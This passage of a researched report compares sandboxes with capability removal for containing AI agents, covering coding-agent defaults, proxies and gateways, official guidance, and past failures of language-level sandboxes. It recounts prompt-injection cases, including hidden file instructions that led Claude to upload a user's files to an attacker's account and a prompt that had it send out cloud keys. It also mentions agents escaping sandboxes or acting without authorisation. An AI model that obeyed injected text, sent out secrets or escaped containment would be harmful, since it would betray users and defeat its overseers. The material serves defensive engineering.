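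Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not combine the results into a ranking. A total score would require deciding how many days of missing fixes are as bad as one leaked serial number, and that depends on what the operator is afraid of. They judge each product on four questions: how hard it is to escape, how much it reveals, whether operators can strengthen it, and whether fixes arrive. No product passes all four without reservations. Only gVisor passes on escape without reservations, and Daytona passes only on fixes. The researchers did not attack any of the products, so they based these judgements on each product's design and history.

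### Why zero published flaws is not a good record

libkrun, the software under microsandbox, had no published flaws at all. That could mean that it has none, that nobody has looked, or that its developers fixed some without announcing them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think the first is improbable for any program of this size, and libkrun has about 72,000 lines. They consider it most likely that few people have looked. They found no academic study of its security and no sign of public fuzzing, a form of testing in which a program feeds another huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. They therefore left libkrun out of the ranking on flaws and describe its risk as unmeasured, which is different from low.

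A sandbox can have several recorded flaws because people have searched harder for them. Google continuously fuzzes gVisor and publishes the results. gVisor's developers released fixes for four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the flaws appeared in public databases, so users who kept gVisor up to date were protected before most people could have read about them.

Tests also help only if they are run. Cloud Hypervisor's developers have written 18 fuzzing programs, including one for the virtual disk, but their automatic checks only confirm that these programs compile and don't run them. In May 2026 the developers announced a serious flaw in the virtual disk that could let a program take over the host. Someone had found it by reviewing the code by hand.

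### What coding agents do by default

Claude Code and Codex both restrict processes on the user's own machine, but their defaults differ. Anthropic's documentation says Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Until then, the agent relies on permission rules, the user's approval and auto mode. Codex starts with its sandbox on, though OpenAI recommends a stricter read-only mode for folders without version control, where users can't easily undo changes.

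| | Claude Code, sandbox on | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Files that commands can change | The project, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The project and temporary folders |
| Files that commands can read | Nearly everything on the computer | Files outside the project too, unless the user sets up a profile that denies this |
| Network | Each new host needs approval | Off |
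| What the sandbox covers | Shell commands and the programs they start | Shell commands and the programs they start |
| When a command fails inside | The agent can ask to run it outside | The agent can ask to run it outside |

Both also protect some files inside the project, such as the agent's own settings. A command that changed those settings could give the agent more access the next time it starts.

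The most surprising of these defaults is the right to read almost everything, including any files of passwords and keys that the user hasn't listed as forbidden. The University of Vermont's staff help page, *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, describes assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads as the most common mistake. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox, as do tools from connected servers. A rule that hides a file from shell commands doesn't stop the built-in reading tool, which follows a separate set of rules.

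Claude Code has two more gaps that a user may not expect. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing, commands run without it. And if the user has turned off permission requests, commands can contact any host, and the agent can rerun a failed command outside the sandbox without asking. Settings can close both gaps. Anthropic advises against relying on the built-in sandbox alone for unattended work, and recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

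Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system can't enforce the chosen limits, but its defaults also have gaps. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that a file an agent writes inside the sandbox may later run outside it. If the agent alters a build script, for example, and a developer later runs it outside the sandbox, the script has all of the developer's permissions. Turning on the network also gives commands unrestricted access unless the user adds rules about hosts. OpenAI's internal policy for Codex instead allows expected hosts, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

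### Authority inside the sandbox

The main objection to containment is that a sandbox confines programs but lets each of them use everything inside it. The compiler, the test script and a newly downloaded package can all read the project and contact every permitted host. In object-capability terms, the sandbox replaces the user's ambient authority with a smaller ambient authority.

Anthropic describes one such case in Cowork, whose allowlist included Anthropic's servers because Cowork needs them to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's own key to Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. In Anthropic's words, the sandbox "worked perfectly". Willison's agent had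 used the same kind of opening for a good purpose, when its permission to use GitHub turned out to let it run programs on GitHub's computers.

Defenders reply that sensitive data can stay outside the sandbox. A password that never enters it can't leak from it, whether through a mistake, an attacker or the model's own plan. In an exercise at Anthropic, a colleague tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that asked it, among routine steps, to send the employee's cloud keys to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, the model had no reason to treat it as suspicious. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network traffic would have helped.

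Agents need passwords for some jobs, and several products now let a program use one without seeing it. The sandbox contains a meaningless placeholder, and a proxy outside replaces it with the real password in requests to approved hosts. Claude Code and Deno's hosted sandbox both offer this as an option. The agent can't pass the password to anyone, but it can still do everything the password allows. For example, if a GitHub token permits deleting a repository, an agent with the placeholder can delete it.

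A proxy can also check what a request does. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the cloud version of Claude Code sends changes to GitHub. The sandbox holds a limited credential, and a proxy adds the real token after confirming that the agent is changing only its assigned branch. Anthropic repaired Cowork similarly, with a proxy that rejects any key except the one issued to the current session. The company now suggests treating each allowlist entry as "a capability grant", so the agent's authority includes everything a permitted host can do.

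This answers the objection well, but it weakens the argument from generality, because someone again has to work out what the task needs, although a list of hosts, folders and passwords is much shorter than a list of every operation. The checks are also new code that has to be correct. Anthropic says that the virtual machines, seccomp and gVisor in its products have been dependable, but that the proxy it wrote itself failed. And if an agent's task is to edit a project, no proxy can prevent it from editing the project badly.

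It is hard to tell from published work how much safety each approach provides for the same loss of usefulness. Rashidi found that researchers test sandboxes and capability designs against attackers but almost never compare the two on the same tasks.

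## The case for using both

Many engineers use both designs because, they argue, removal and containment serve different purposes. Removal determines what an agent can ask for, and containment limits the damage if the code that enforces that restriction is wrong.

Suppose the invoice agent's one function mistakenly passes the model's text to a command line. If the function runs on the company's main server, the agent could do anything the server's account allows. If it runs in its own virtual machine, with a read-only login to the invoice store and no other connections, the agent could read invoices outside its task but couldn't change them or reach other computers. Leaving capabilities out also protects the sandbox, because an agent that can't run programs has to find a flaw in the function before it can attack the virtual machine.

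### Sandboxes that start empty

Some sandboxes are built by leaving powers out. The best-known example is WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that began in web browsers. A WebAssembly program, called a module, can calculate and use its own block of memory, but the format has no instruction for making a system call. To do anything else, the module must call a function on its list of imports, and the software that runs the module controls what is supplied for each one. An engineer therefore starts with no outside powers and adds the ones the module needs, rather than starting with the hundreds of kinds of system call available to a container and removing some.

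Suppose an agent has written a program that sorts the lines of a file called `input.txt`, and the user has given it access to one project folder. The program opens the file like this:

1. Before the program starts, the runtime opens the project folder and enters it in a table of things this module may use. The module knows the folder as `/work` and refers to it by its number in the table, say 3.
2. The program tries to open `/work/input.txt`. Library code inside the module matches the start of that name to folder 3. It then calls the imported function for opening files, passing the number 3 and the rest of the name.
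3. The runtime checks that the table has a folder numbered 3. It follows the name from there and rejects any that leads outside the folder, such as one that climbs to the folder above.
4. The runtime makes the system call to the host's kernel, enters the open file in the table as number 4, and returns that number to the program.
5. The program calls another import to read from number 4, and the runtime copies the contents into the module's memory.

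If the program tries to open a password file elsewhere on the computer, the library code finds no matching folder. Malicious code could skip the library and make up a number, but the runtime's table would have no entry for it. The module is much like `cat` when it receives an open file instead of a name. If the runtime supplies no import for network connections, the module has no function to call to make one.

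Some runtimes can also count the instructions a module executes and stop it after a set number. This ends infinite loops, which Joe-E doesn't prevent. An instruction limit is more predictable than a time limit because the same program stops at the same point on a fast or slow computer.

Isolates apply a similar idea to JavaScript. An isolate is an instance, with its own memory, of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. JavaScript itself has no functions for opening files or contacting other computers. Browsers and servers add those functions, so code in an isolate without them can only calculate.

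Modules and isolates usually run inside an ordinary process on the host. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the runtime can do whatever that process is allowed to do, which may be a lot. An engineer can reduce this risk by putting the whole process in a container or virtual machine.

### A box with a gateway

Other designs let the agent run freely inside a sandbox and put the controls at the sandbox's exit. In the January 2026 essay *Agent Safety is a Box*, Amazon Web Services engineer Brooker describes how this works in the cloud, using AWS products as the example. Each agent session has an isolated environment where the agent can run its loop, execute code it has written and store files. Network rules block all outgoing traffic except to a gateway, which Brooker calls "the singular hole in the box."

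The gateway controls which tools the agent has and checks each call against a policy. Because it runs outside the agent's environment, text that misleads the model can't change the policy. Brooker gives the example of a shop that allows one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. If the gateway enforces this correctly, the shop can work out the most it could lose without knowing about the latest prompt injections.

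The essay's sample policy is weaker than that. It allows any refund under 500, so a misled agent could keep issuing refunds of 499. To enforce one refund per order, the gateway or the refund tool would have to record earlier refunds.

Brooker says little about credentials. IronCurtain, a research prototype of a personal agent, keeps them outside the box too. Its agent writes code that runs in an isolate and can only call functions. When the code tries to send an email, a trusted process outside the isolate receives the recipient and subject as separate fields, then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user. Once the call is allowed, a tool server that holds the login sends the email. Because the recipient is a separate field, a rule can depend on whether that person is in the user's contacts. That would be much harder if the agent sent ordinary web requests.

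An agent in this arrangement has no password to leak and cannot change its own rules. It can still do anything the rules allow, including sending a false message to someone in the user's contacts, so broad permissions leave plenty of room for harm. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project, using internet access that the testers had deliberately given it. Brooker notes that the tools must also be free of side effects that an agent could exploit.

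*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that restricts both the sandbox and the gateway. Before an agent starts, it must list what its task needs, and the system generates only the functions on that list. If the list doesn't mention the network, the agent's environment contains no network functions. The gateway holds the keys and handles each protocol, so the agent can request that a message be sent but can't compose its own network traffic.

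The proposal depends on these functions not adding up to a general-purpose computer, which will be difficult to ensure for coding agents. An agent would be allowed to request compiling and testing, and a test is a program that the agent may have written itself. The system would have to run those tests somewhere, and a sandbox is the obvious place.

### Combining code analysis with small sandboxes

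An agent's tools may do more than their descriptions mention. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that writes a file and quietly reports the file's length to a statistics service. They propose checking the tool's code before the agent uses it, but they don't think this is enough. An analysis that runs in advance has to consider every possible use of the tool. It can establish that the tool writes files, but not which file it will write on a particular occasion, so it would have to reject many harmless tools.

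A sandbox around the whole tool has a different problem, because its rules stay the same from one call to the next. Adam and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku could copy a settings file containing a secret key into a new project and then publish the project. A sandbox with no network connection would stop this, but it would also stop the user from publishing anything, so the researchers expect users to turn it off.

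In the proposed solution, the tool's developer puts a small sandbox around each operation that affects the outside world. Each call comes with its own rules, such as permission to write only in the project folder. The code analysis then checks that the developer hasn't left any such operation outside a sandbox or altered the rules on the way. In a preliminary test on one real tool server, the analysis correctly checked the sandboxes and found operations that lacked one.

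The analysis and the sandboxes do different jobs, and the sandboxes can't make up for a mistake in the analysis, because an operation that the analysis misses may have no sandbox around it.

### What official guidance recommends

Developers on each side recommend using parts of the other approach. TACIT's developers advise adding a sandbox when an agent starts external programs. For sandboxing coding agents, NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine, so that the agent doesn't share the host's kernel, but it also recommends keeping secrets from the agent. Anthropic suggests that high-security users combine a container, limits on file and network access, and a proxy that checks requests.

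The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency wants agents always to run in sandboxes. Because an agent might exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the NCSC recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that they are set up correctly. Its scale for isolating the computer ranges from an agent sharing a machine with other work, with no separation, to one running on dedicated hardware.

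The NCSC also has a scale for network access. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists its four levels:

1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. The agent can reach only approved destinations.
3. The agent can reach only the service that runs its model.
4. The agent has no outside connection, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

Each level removes a capability that the level below allows, so the advice on sandboxes is partly advice on leaving capabilities out. Even Level 3 might not have prevented the theft of files from Cowork, because the attacker had Claude upload them to Anthropic's own service.

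The NCSC also recommends limiting the credentials an agent holds. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, and a proxy can hold its passwords. The agency wants operators to be able to halt an agent immediately. Stopping its process may not be enough, so they should also be able to cut its network access and its connection to the model.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, which goes against the argument for giving them general powers. The Centre wrote this earlier guidance with partners including the NCSC and agencies from the US, Canada and New Zealand.

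### When layers fail together

Two layers are much safer than one only if they tend to fail in different deployments. Suppose removal fails in 1 deployment out of 100, and so does the sandbox. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in 1 deployment out of 10,000. But if a single mistake disables both in 1 deployment out of 500, they fail together at least 20 times as often. How much the sandbox adds therefore depends on how often it fails when removal has already failed.

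A test by Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running containers, gives some evidence for layering protections, but it doesn't measure the effect of both leaving capabilities out and using a sandbox. Red Hat ran three copies of a coding agent. The first ran in a virtual machine with its own kernel. The second shared the host's kernel but ran under OpenShell, NVIDIA software that restricts file access and sends all network traffic through a proxy. The third ran under OpenShell inside a virtual machine.

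Red Hat then tried two attacks. One sent secrets to an outside server, and the other exploited a Linux kernel flaw that lets an ordinary program alter files shared with other containers.

| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send secrets out | Secrets leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Exploit the kernel flaw | Blocked | Host compromised | Blocked |

Red Hat itself ran the command that sent the secrets, without involving the model, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model would have followed an injected instruction. This makes it a useful test of whether the proxy still works when the model has failed.

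But each attack faced only one defence that could stop it. The virtual machine doesn't stop secrets from getting out, so a mistake in the proxy's rules would leak them even from the copy with both layers. Red Hat describes the layers as complementary, not redundant, which fits the results. The results show that the products cover different threats, but they don't show how often both would fail against the same one.

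One layer's failure can also disable another. OpenShell's proxy uses the same kernel as the agent, and Red Hat warns that an attack on the kernel could corrupt the proxy. Putting both in a virtual machine protects the host, but they then share the virtual machine's kernel. An agent that took over that kernel could probably disable the proxy and send data out. Brooker's design avoids this by putting the gateway outside the agent's environment. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC similarly advises separating the agent from its supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model.

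Separate machines don't help if one administrator makes the same mistake on both. An administrator who thinks of a code-hosting site as a place to download packages may add it to both the sandbox's allowlist and the gateway's. Both layers will then let the agent upload private files there. IronCurtain has a similar weakness because language models turn the user's plain-English rules into a policy and then check the result. If the models misread a rule the same way at both steps, the check won't catch the error.

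Both layers can also fail together because the attacker is skilled. An agent that has already found a flaw in its gateway is probably good at finding flaws, so its sandbox is more likely than average to fail. This matters more as models improve. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Trail of Bits, a security company that tested a model specialised in cybersecurity and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain such an agent. Adding a second layer with different code should make escape harder, but tests against weaker attackers can't measure how much harder.

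Each gateway also adds to the trusted base. It has to interpret messages from a possibly hostile agent, and it holds the credentials the design was meant to protect. In AgenticOS it also handles several complicated network protocols. A flaw in a gateway that serves many agents could expose all their credentials at once. Anthropic's established sandboxes held while the proxy it had written itself failed, which suggests that this risk is real. A gateway is still usually better than leaving credentials in the sandbox.

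IronCurtain's developer thinks some layers aren't worth adding. The prototype runs its V8 isolate without a container because the developer considers the threat to be a model making malicious tool calls, not a model breaking out of the isolate. Against malicious tool calls, a container would add complexity without adding security. But the agent also writes the code that runs in the isolate, so a capable model could attack V8 itself, and the policy process would not detect the attack. IronCurtain sandboxes its tool servers in case one has a flaw, and the same reasoning applies to the isolate.

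## Can powers be taken out of an existing language?

The argument for object capabilities assumes that code can affect the outside world only through references it holds. Few popular languages meet this condition, so programmers have often tried to impose it by blocking the dangerous parts of a full language. In Python and JavaScript, people kept finding new ways to reach the blocked powers. Java's developers eventually gave up on their own attempt, mostly because it took too much work to maintain and hardly anyone used it.

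This history matters most for agents that write programs, as agents using TACIT and IronCurtain do. An agent that can only request tools by name can't use a tool that isn't there. A program running inside an interpreter has many more options, because it can examine the objects around it and follow their connections to other objects.

### How a change to Python undid its restricted mode

Python used to include a module, rexec, for running untrusted code. According to *Restricted Execution* in the Python documentation, a trusted program set up a "padded cell" with limited permissions. Code inside could reach sensitive resources only through interfaces the trusted program had defined.

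Python 2.2 then introduced new-style classes, which merged built-in types, such as lists, with the classes that programmers define. Hylton (2003), in *rexec.py unuseable*, explains that Python's developers had designed newer features like this one without taking rexec into account. Untrusted code could now get the interpreter to run it without any restrictions.

Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, wanted to drop restricted execution altogether. In *known obvious thing or bug (rexec)?*, van Rossum (2002) argued that without vastly more reviewing and testing, someone would naively rely on it to protect real data and get broken into. When another developer replied that such large changes to the language were rare, van Rossum answered that "every change is a potential security hole."

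In January 2003 van Rossum disabled Python's rexec module. The note on that change, *python/dist/src/Lib rexec.py,1.46,1.47* (2003), begins "Sabotage rexec.py." The module never came back into use, and Python 3 removed it, according to the Python documentation's *rexec*.

Other software depended on rexec. The database PostgreSQL let ordinary users write functions in Python and used rexec to limit those functions. A PostgreSQL developer complained that without rexec, Python would be suitable only for users with full administrative power. Van Rossum replied, in *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+*, that nobody should trust rexec with recent versions of Python anyway, because quite a few attacks were already known. PostgreSQL's users had lost a protection because of a change to Python's classes.

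### Three years of pysandbox

In 2009 a programmer known as Tav tried to revive restricted execution with a six-line patch. The idea came from E, the capability language. A trusted program would give untrusted code a few functions to call, and the patch would block the handful of features that let code look inside a function. In the discussion that van Rossum (2009) started, the Python developer Benjamin Peterson doubted that anyone could maintain this, since later versions of Python would surely add new ways around it.

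Tav challenged Python's developers to break a demonstration, and they quickly did. Victor Stinner, one of those developers, still thought the idea was promising, added more protections, and released the result as pysandbox in June 2010.

Three months later, someone found that sandboxed code could tamper with the table of built-in functions that the sandbox relied on. Stinner fixed this, but someone found another way to do it. More flaws followed seven months after that. In autumn 2013, a security challenge exposed two new flaws in less than a day. One let sandboxed code read files through error messages, and the other let it reach the trusted program's variables through Python's features for examining running code.

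Stinner repaired both and then gave up. In *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013), he called the project "broken by design" and gave two reasons.

The language a sandboxed programmer sees is only a small part of the code that has to be correct. Pysandbox had blocked the function that opens files, but other parts of the Python interpreter also read files, including the part that prepares error messages. Two of the interpreter's main directories contained more than 126,000 lines of C. Pysandbox's security depended on all of that code, and a single mistake anywhere in it could be enough to let a program escape.

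The second is that the repairs made pysandbox too restrictive to be useful. Each one blocked another feature, until sandboxed code couldn't even delete an entry from a dictionary, one of Python's basic ways of storing data. Users couldn't switch off individual protections because the sandbox needed all of them. Stinner thought pysandbox was no longer practical for anything more complicated than simple arithmetic.

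Stinner advised leaving Python intact and running the entire process inside an external sandbox, such as one that uses seccomp to limit system calls. The pysandbox project page now includes the advice to "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!"

### Whether the amount of code matters

Not everyone accepted Stinner's reasoning. In 2016 a programmer called Jon announced another restricted version of Python and invited people to break it. Stinner objected that just letting code use text strings exposed about 20,000 lines of C that Jon hadn't reviewed.

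D'Aprano (2016), in *Challenge*, replied that sandboxed code can call only the 44 public methods that strings have, not arbitrary lines of C. If a method returns only "true" or "false", the caller gets nothing else, so it doesn't matter what the code behind the method can reach. Jon could check all 44 and block the dangerous ones.

D'Aprano is right that a large program can offer a small, safe set of operations. Object capabilities depend on the same idea. The function that reads invoices, for example, holds a login but returns only text. But the argument holds only if the reviewer finds every dangerous operation, and within a few minutes Stinner had found a string method that revealed more than it should. The reviewer also has to check again whenever the language changes.

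The C code must also be free of memory errors, as D'Aprano acknowledged. An attacker who can corrupt the interpreter's memory may be able to run any code, whatever the method was supposed to return. Peterson pointed out in 2009 that ordinary Python code could easily crash the interpreter. Van Rossum replied that most of the known crashes stopped the program immediately and gave an attacker nothing to exploit. Crashes that had not yet been discovered could still be exploitable.

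D'Aprano also thought it unfair to hold Jon to a higher standard than the developers of operating systems, whose products have exploitable bugs too. But kernel developers know that the kernel has to keep programs apart, and they can consider this whenever they change it. Python's developers had decided in 2003 not to take on that job, so Jon would have had to keep up with changes made by people who weren't trying to protect the sandbox.

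### Repeated escapes from vm2

A similar example in JavaScript is vm2, a library for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. vm2 runs untrusted code in the same process as the program that uses it, and separates the two with a proxy, an object that filters every interaction between them.

Singapore's cybersecurity agency, the CSA, issued three warnings about vm2 in seven months. Its *Critical Vulnerability in vm2 Sandbox* (2022) described an escape rated 10 out of 10 for severity. *Critical Vulnerability in vm2 Library* (2023) and *Critical Vulnerabilities in vm2 Library* (2023), issued ten days apart in April, covered three more escapes, each rated 9.8.

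Patrik Simek, who had started vm2 nine years earlier, ended the project that July. In a farewell notice, he blamed the growing complexity of Node.js and described the latest escape as "so complicated that fixing it seems impossible." In its *Warning*, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium told users that two critical flaws would not be fixed.

Simek revived vm2 in late October 2025 without explaining why, according to heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*. By January 2026 there was another critical escape, because vm2 filtered what untrusted code could pass to one version of a function but not to a second version.

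A batch of critical flaws appeared in May. The Hacker News (2026) counted twelve, and CSO Online's *13 new critical holes in JavaScript sandbox allow execution of arbitrary code* (2026) counted thirteen. One bypassed the fix for a flaw that the Belgian agency had warned about in 2023. Another, which OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) rates 9.8, affected only version 25 of Node.js, which suggests that a change in Node.js had opened a new way out of the sandbox, as new-style classes did in Python. In September, OffSeq (2026), a threat-intelligence service, reported another critical flaw, which let code bypass the check on which outside modules it may load.

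A sudden increase in published flaws may mean that more people were looking for them, not that the library had become worse. But vm2's developers write on the project page, "New bypasses will likely be discovered in the future." They explain that JavaScript offers so many ways to get from one object to another that a completely secure sandbox inside the same process is extremely difficult to build. They recommend stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources, and they gave the same warning with vm2 version 3.11.5.

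In 2023 Simek recommended switching to isolated-vm, which gives untrusted code its own isolate. But according to vm2's current page, isolated-vm is in maintenance mode and its users have to update the JavaScript engine themselves.

### Java's permission checks

Java was designed from the start to run strangers' programs. In the 1990s, web pages could include small Java programs called applets, and a part of Java called the Security Manager kept them away from the user's files and network. Java's library had only eight main packages, and its code checked with the Security Manager before doing anything sensitive. The Security Manager blocked such actions for applets but allowed them for programs installed on the user's computer.

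The library then grew quickly, and letting every trusted program use all of it began to look unwise. Java 1.2 therefore adopted least privilege, according to *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), a proposal from OpenJDK, the project that develops Java. All code started without permissions, and users could grant specific permissions to specific programs.

The Security Manager decides whether a program may open a file by checking the permissions of all the code whose calls led to the request. This stops an untrusted program from opening the file through a more trusted library. But it also blocks the library when it needs to read a file for a legitimate purpose of its own. For example, a program without permission to read files may request the local time, and the library has to read a file of time zones to provide it. The library must then instruct the Security Manager to consider only the library's own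 permissions.

By the time OpenJDK decided to disable the Security Manager, over 1,000 methods in the library had to check for permission and over 1,200 had to use stronger permissions than their caller's. Mullan and Buckley say in *JEP 486* that a team of developers reviewed every change to these methods. A method could let untrusted code do something it shouldn't if it lacked a necessary check or, like Tymshare's compiler, used its own permissions too freely.

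OpenJDK gives several reasons why few people thought this worthwhile. Browsers had stopped running applets, which had been the Security Manager's main use. It couldn't address 19 of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software flaw on a 2020 industry list. It was slow, so Java left it off by default. To restrict just one thing, such as which files a program could read, a developer also had to work out and grant every other permission the program and its libraries needed, so many gave up and granted everything.

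Java 17 began warning users that the Security Manager would be removed, and OpenJDK's developers saw hardly any discussion of the warnings. In *New candidate JEP*, Reinhold (2024) announced the plan to disable the Security Manager permanently. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* describes how Java 24 did this. Mullan and Buckley recommend restricting Java programs with containers, virtual machines and the operating system's own controls, which is similar to Stinner's recommendation for Python.

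OpenJDK doesn't attribute the end of the Security Manager to a particular escape, so this case is weaker evidence than pysandbox or vm2 that attackers will get through. It is stronger evidence about how much work this approach takes, because a well-funded team that controlled the whole language and reviewed every relevant change for a quarter of a century still decided that the results didn't justify the effort.

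Many Java developers using the Security Manager granted code every permission when granting only the ones it needed was tedious. Supporters of capabilities can fairly answer that the Security Manager kept permissions in separate lists, which they object to, and that passing an open file to a function takes no extra list. But programmers could also grant too much in a capability system if passing references became tedious.

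### Caja, and why Google retired it

Google's Caja is the closest of these projects to object capabilities. Websites usually strip scripts from content that outsiders supply. *Caja* (Miller, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) describes a way to keep the scripts by translating an outsider's HTML and JavaScript into a restricted form that a site could safely include in its own pages. The site could then decide which objects to pass to the scripts. Scripts from several companies could run on one page and exchange objects without being able to steal the user's cookies or send the user to a fraudulent site.

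Caja's developers had to keep up with browsers as well as with JavaScript. *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06* (Reid, 2019) describes a flaw in Caja's HTML filter. After Caja had replaced forbidden elements, a browser could interpret the text inside them differently, which let through markup that Caja had never checked. This flaw would have exposed the page even if the restrictions on JavaScript had been perfect.

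Google closed Caja in January 2021. According to the closing notice on its project page, nobody had been actively updating it to match the latest web security research, and as a result Google's own engineers and outside researchers had reported several vulnerabilities. For filtering HTML and CSS, Google directed Caja's users to another of its toolkits.

According to the notice, Caja was retired because of neglect, not its design, so its retirement isn't evidence against object capabilities. Hardened JavaScript continues the part of the work that deals with untrusted scripts. But Caja's retirement suggests that even a well-designed restricted language is safe only while someone maintains it.

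### Hiding a power and never having it

Pysandbox and vm2 ran untrusted code in a process that could still open files, and their developers tried to block every way the code could do so. They could block the ways they knew about, but the languages kept gaining new ones.

The alternative is to run the code on an implementation of the language that doesn't have the power. PyPy, another implementation of Python, has a sandboxed version that works this way. According to PyPy's documentation, a trusted program starts the sandboxed version as a separate process. Whenever the code inside tries to read or write anything, PyPy sends a request to the trusted program, which decides whether to carry it out. The untrusted code can use any feature of Python, including the ones that defeated pysandbox, because exploring PyPy's objects doesn't lead to a working function for opening files.

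WebAssembly does something similar with its imports. Joe-E and Scala's safe mode are in between. They run on ordinary systems whose libraries can open files, but a checker examines each program first and rejects it if it uses anything that could give it that ability. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Coghlan, 2013) quotes a message from the discussion of pysandbox's failure in which another programmer suggested a restricted form of Python with a compiler that does this kind of checking.

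| System | Where the power to open files is | What would give it to untrusted code |
|---|---|---|
| rexec and pysandbox | In the same interpreter, with known routes blocked | A route that nobody blocked, or a mistake in the interpreter |
| vm2 | In the same process, behind proxies | An interaction that the proxies don't filter properly |
| Java's Security Manager | In the library, behind permission checks | A missing check, or a permission that allows too much |
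| Joe-E and Scala's safe mode | In the library, but the checker rejects programs that could reach it | A mistake in the checker or in the list of approved code |
| PyPy's sandbox | In a separate trusted process | A mistake in PyPy, or a request that the trusted process should have refused |
| WebAssembly | In the runtime, which supplies it only as an import | A mistake in the compiler or runtime, or an import that allows too much |

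Hardened JavaScript is harder to classify. JavaScript itself has no function for opening files, so a new compartment starts without one. But the compartment shares a process with the program that created it, and Node.js or a browser may have given that program such functions. This is why the 2025 flaw that let code in a compartment read the outside program's variables was dangerous.

### When the compiler is wrong

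Every row of the table includes some kind of mistake, so a language that never had a power isn't automatically safe. A WebAssembly module has no instruction for making a system call, but the processor that runs it does. A compiler usually translates the module into the processor's instructions before it runs. If the compiler makes a mistake, the module may be able to read or change memory outside its own block, and from there take over the runtime.

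*Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported two mistakes of this kind in Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime. Both were in its compiler, Cranelift, and one affected only computers with ARM64 processors. An operator who gave a module no imports could still have been at risk.

The software around the module matters too. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports that researchers found flaws in sandboxes using Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly. The flaws affected seven products and could have exposed sensitive resources on the host. WebAssembly code can't reach such resources by itself, so either the surrounding software had made them available or the runtime had failed to contain the code.

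These failures are still easier to deal with than pysandbox's. A compiler has a fixed job: to produce machine code that does only what the module's instructions allow. People can test it against that standard, or even prove that it meets it. Pysandbox's author had to find every route through a language that other people kept extending, with no complete list to check against. When Cranelift's developers correct a mistake, properly written modules keep working, whereas each repair to pysandbox took something away from its users.

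The capability-safe languages have only some of this advantage. Scala's proofs don't yet cover safe mode. A proof about a language's rules also doesn't show that the compiler follows them, whereas seL4's proof covers the kernel's actual code. E and Joe-E also rely on people to approve only safe library methods, and E's list of approved methods has turned out to include unsafe ones.

vm2 is popular and attackers have an obvious reason to study it, while few people have had a reason to attack Joe-E. vm2's much longer list of flaws therefore doesn't show that these languages are many times safer.

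Joe-E avoids one of pysandbox's problems because it allows only approved library methods, so a method that Java's developers add later is unavailable until someone approves it. A change to how the language itself behaves could still give programs a way around the restrictions, as happened in Python. Scala's safe mode may be better protected against this because it is part of the official compiler, so the people who change the language can see how a change would affect it. But rexec was also an official part of Python, and Python's developers forgot about it when they redesigned classes. Java's developers did remember the Security Manager, but they had to review thousands of methods. Nobody yet knows how much work it will take to keep safe mode secure as Scala changes.

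## How well sandboxes hold against AI agents

Stinner and Java's developers both came to recommend a sandbox around the whole process, because restricting a language from the inside had proved too hard. But programs escaped from containers and virtual machines long before AI agents existed, and agents have now done so too.

### Escapes before AI agents

Many container escapes begin with an operator's mistake, such as running the container in privileged mode, giving it write access to the host's folders, or letting it send commands to Docker itself. Any of these can give a program inside the container control of the host. Docker's own defaults were also unsafe in version 0.11, where Sebastian Krahmer showed in 2014 that a program in a container could read the host's files. Docker fixed this in version 1.0.

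Other escapes exploit flaws in the container runtime. In 2019, Adam Iwaniuk and Borys Popławski found a flaw in runc that let a program in a container gain full administrator rights on the host. A 2022 flaw in CRI-O, another runtime, let a container change the host's kernel settings.

Containers share that kernel, so a flaw in it can let a program escape even when the operator and the runtime's developers made no mistakes. Two well-known examples are Dirty COW (2016) and Dirty Pipe (2022), which let ordinary programs alter files they were only allowed to read.

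A virtual machine has its own kernel, but the software that imitates its hardware can have flaws. In 2015, Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike disclosed one called VENOM in QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines. The flaw, in QEMU's virtual floppy disk drive, could let a program inside the virtual machine run code on the host.

An operator who notices a bad setting can correct it in minutes, but a flaw in a runtime or kernel remains until someone finds it, the developers fix it and the operator installs the fix.

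### A benchmark with planted weaknesses

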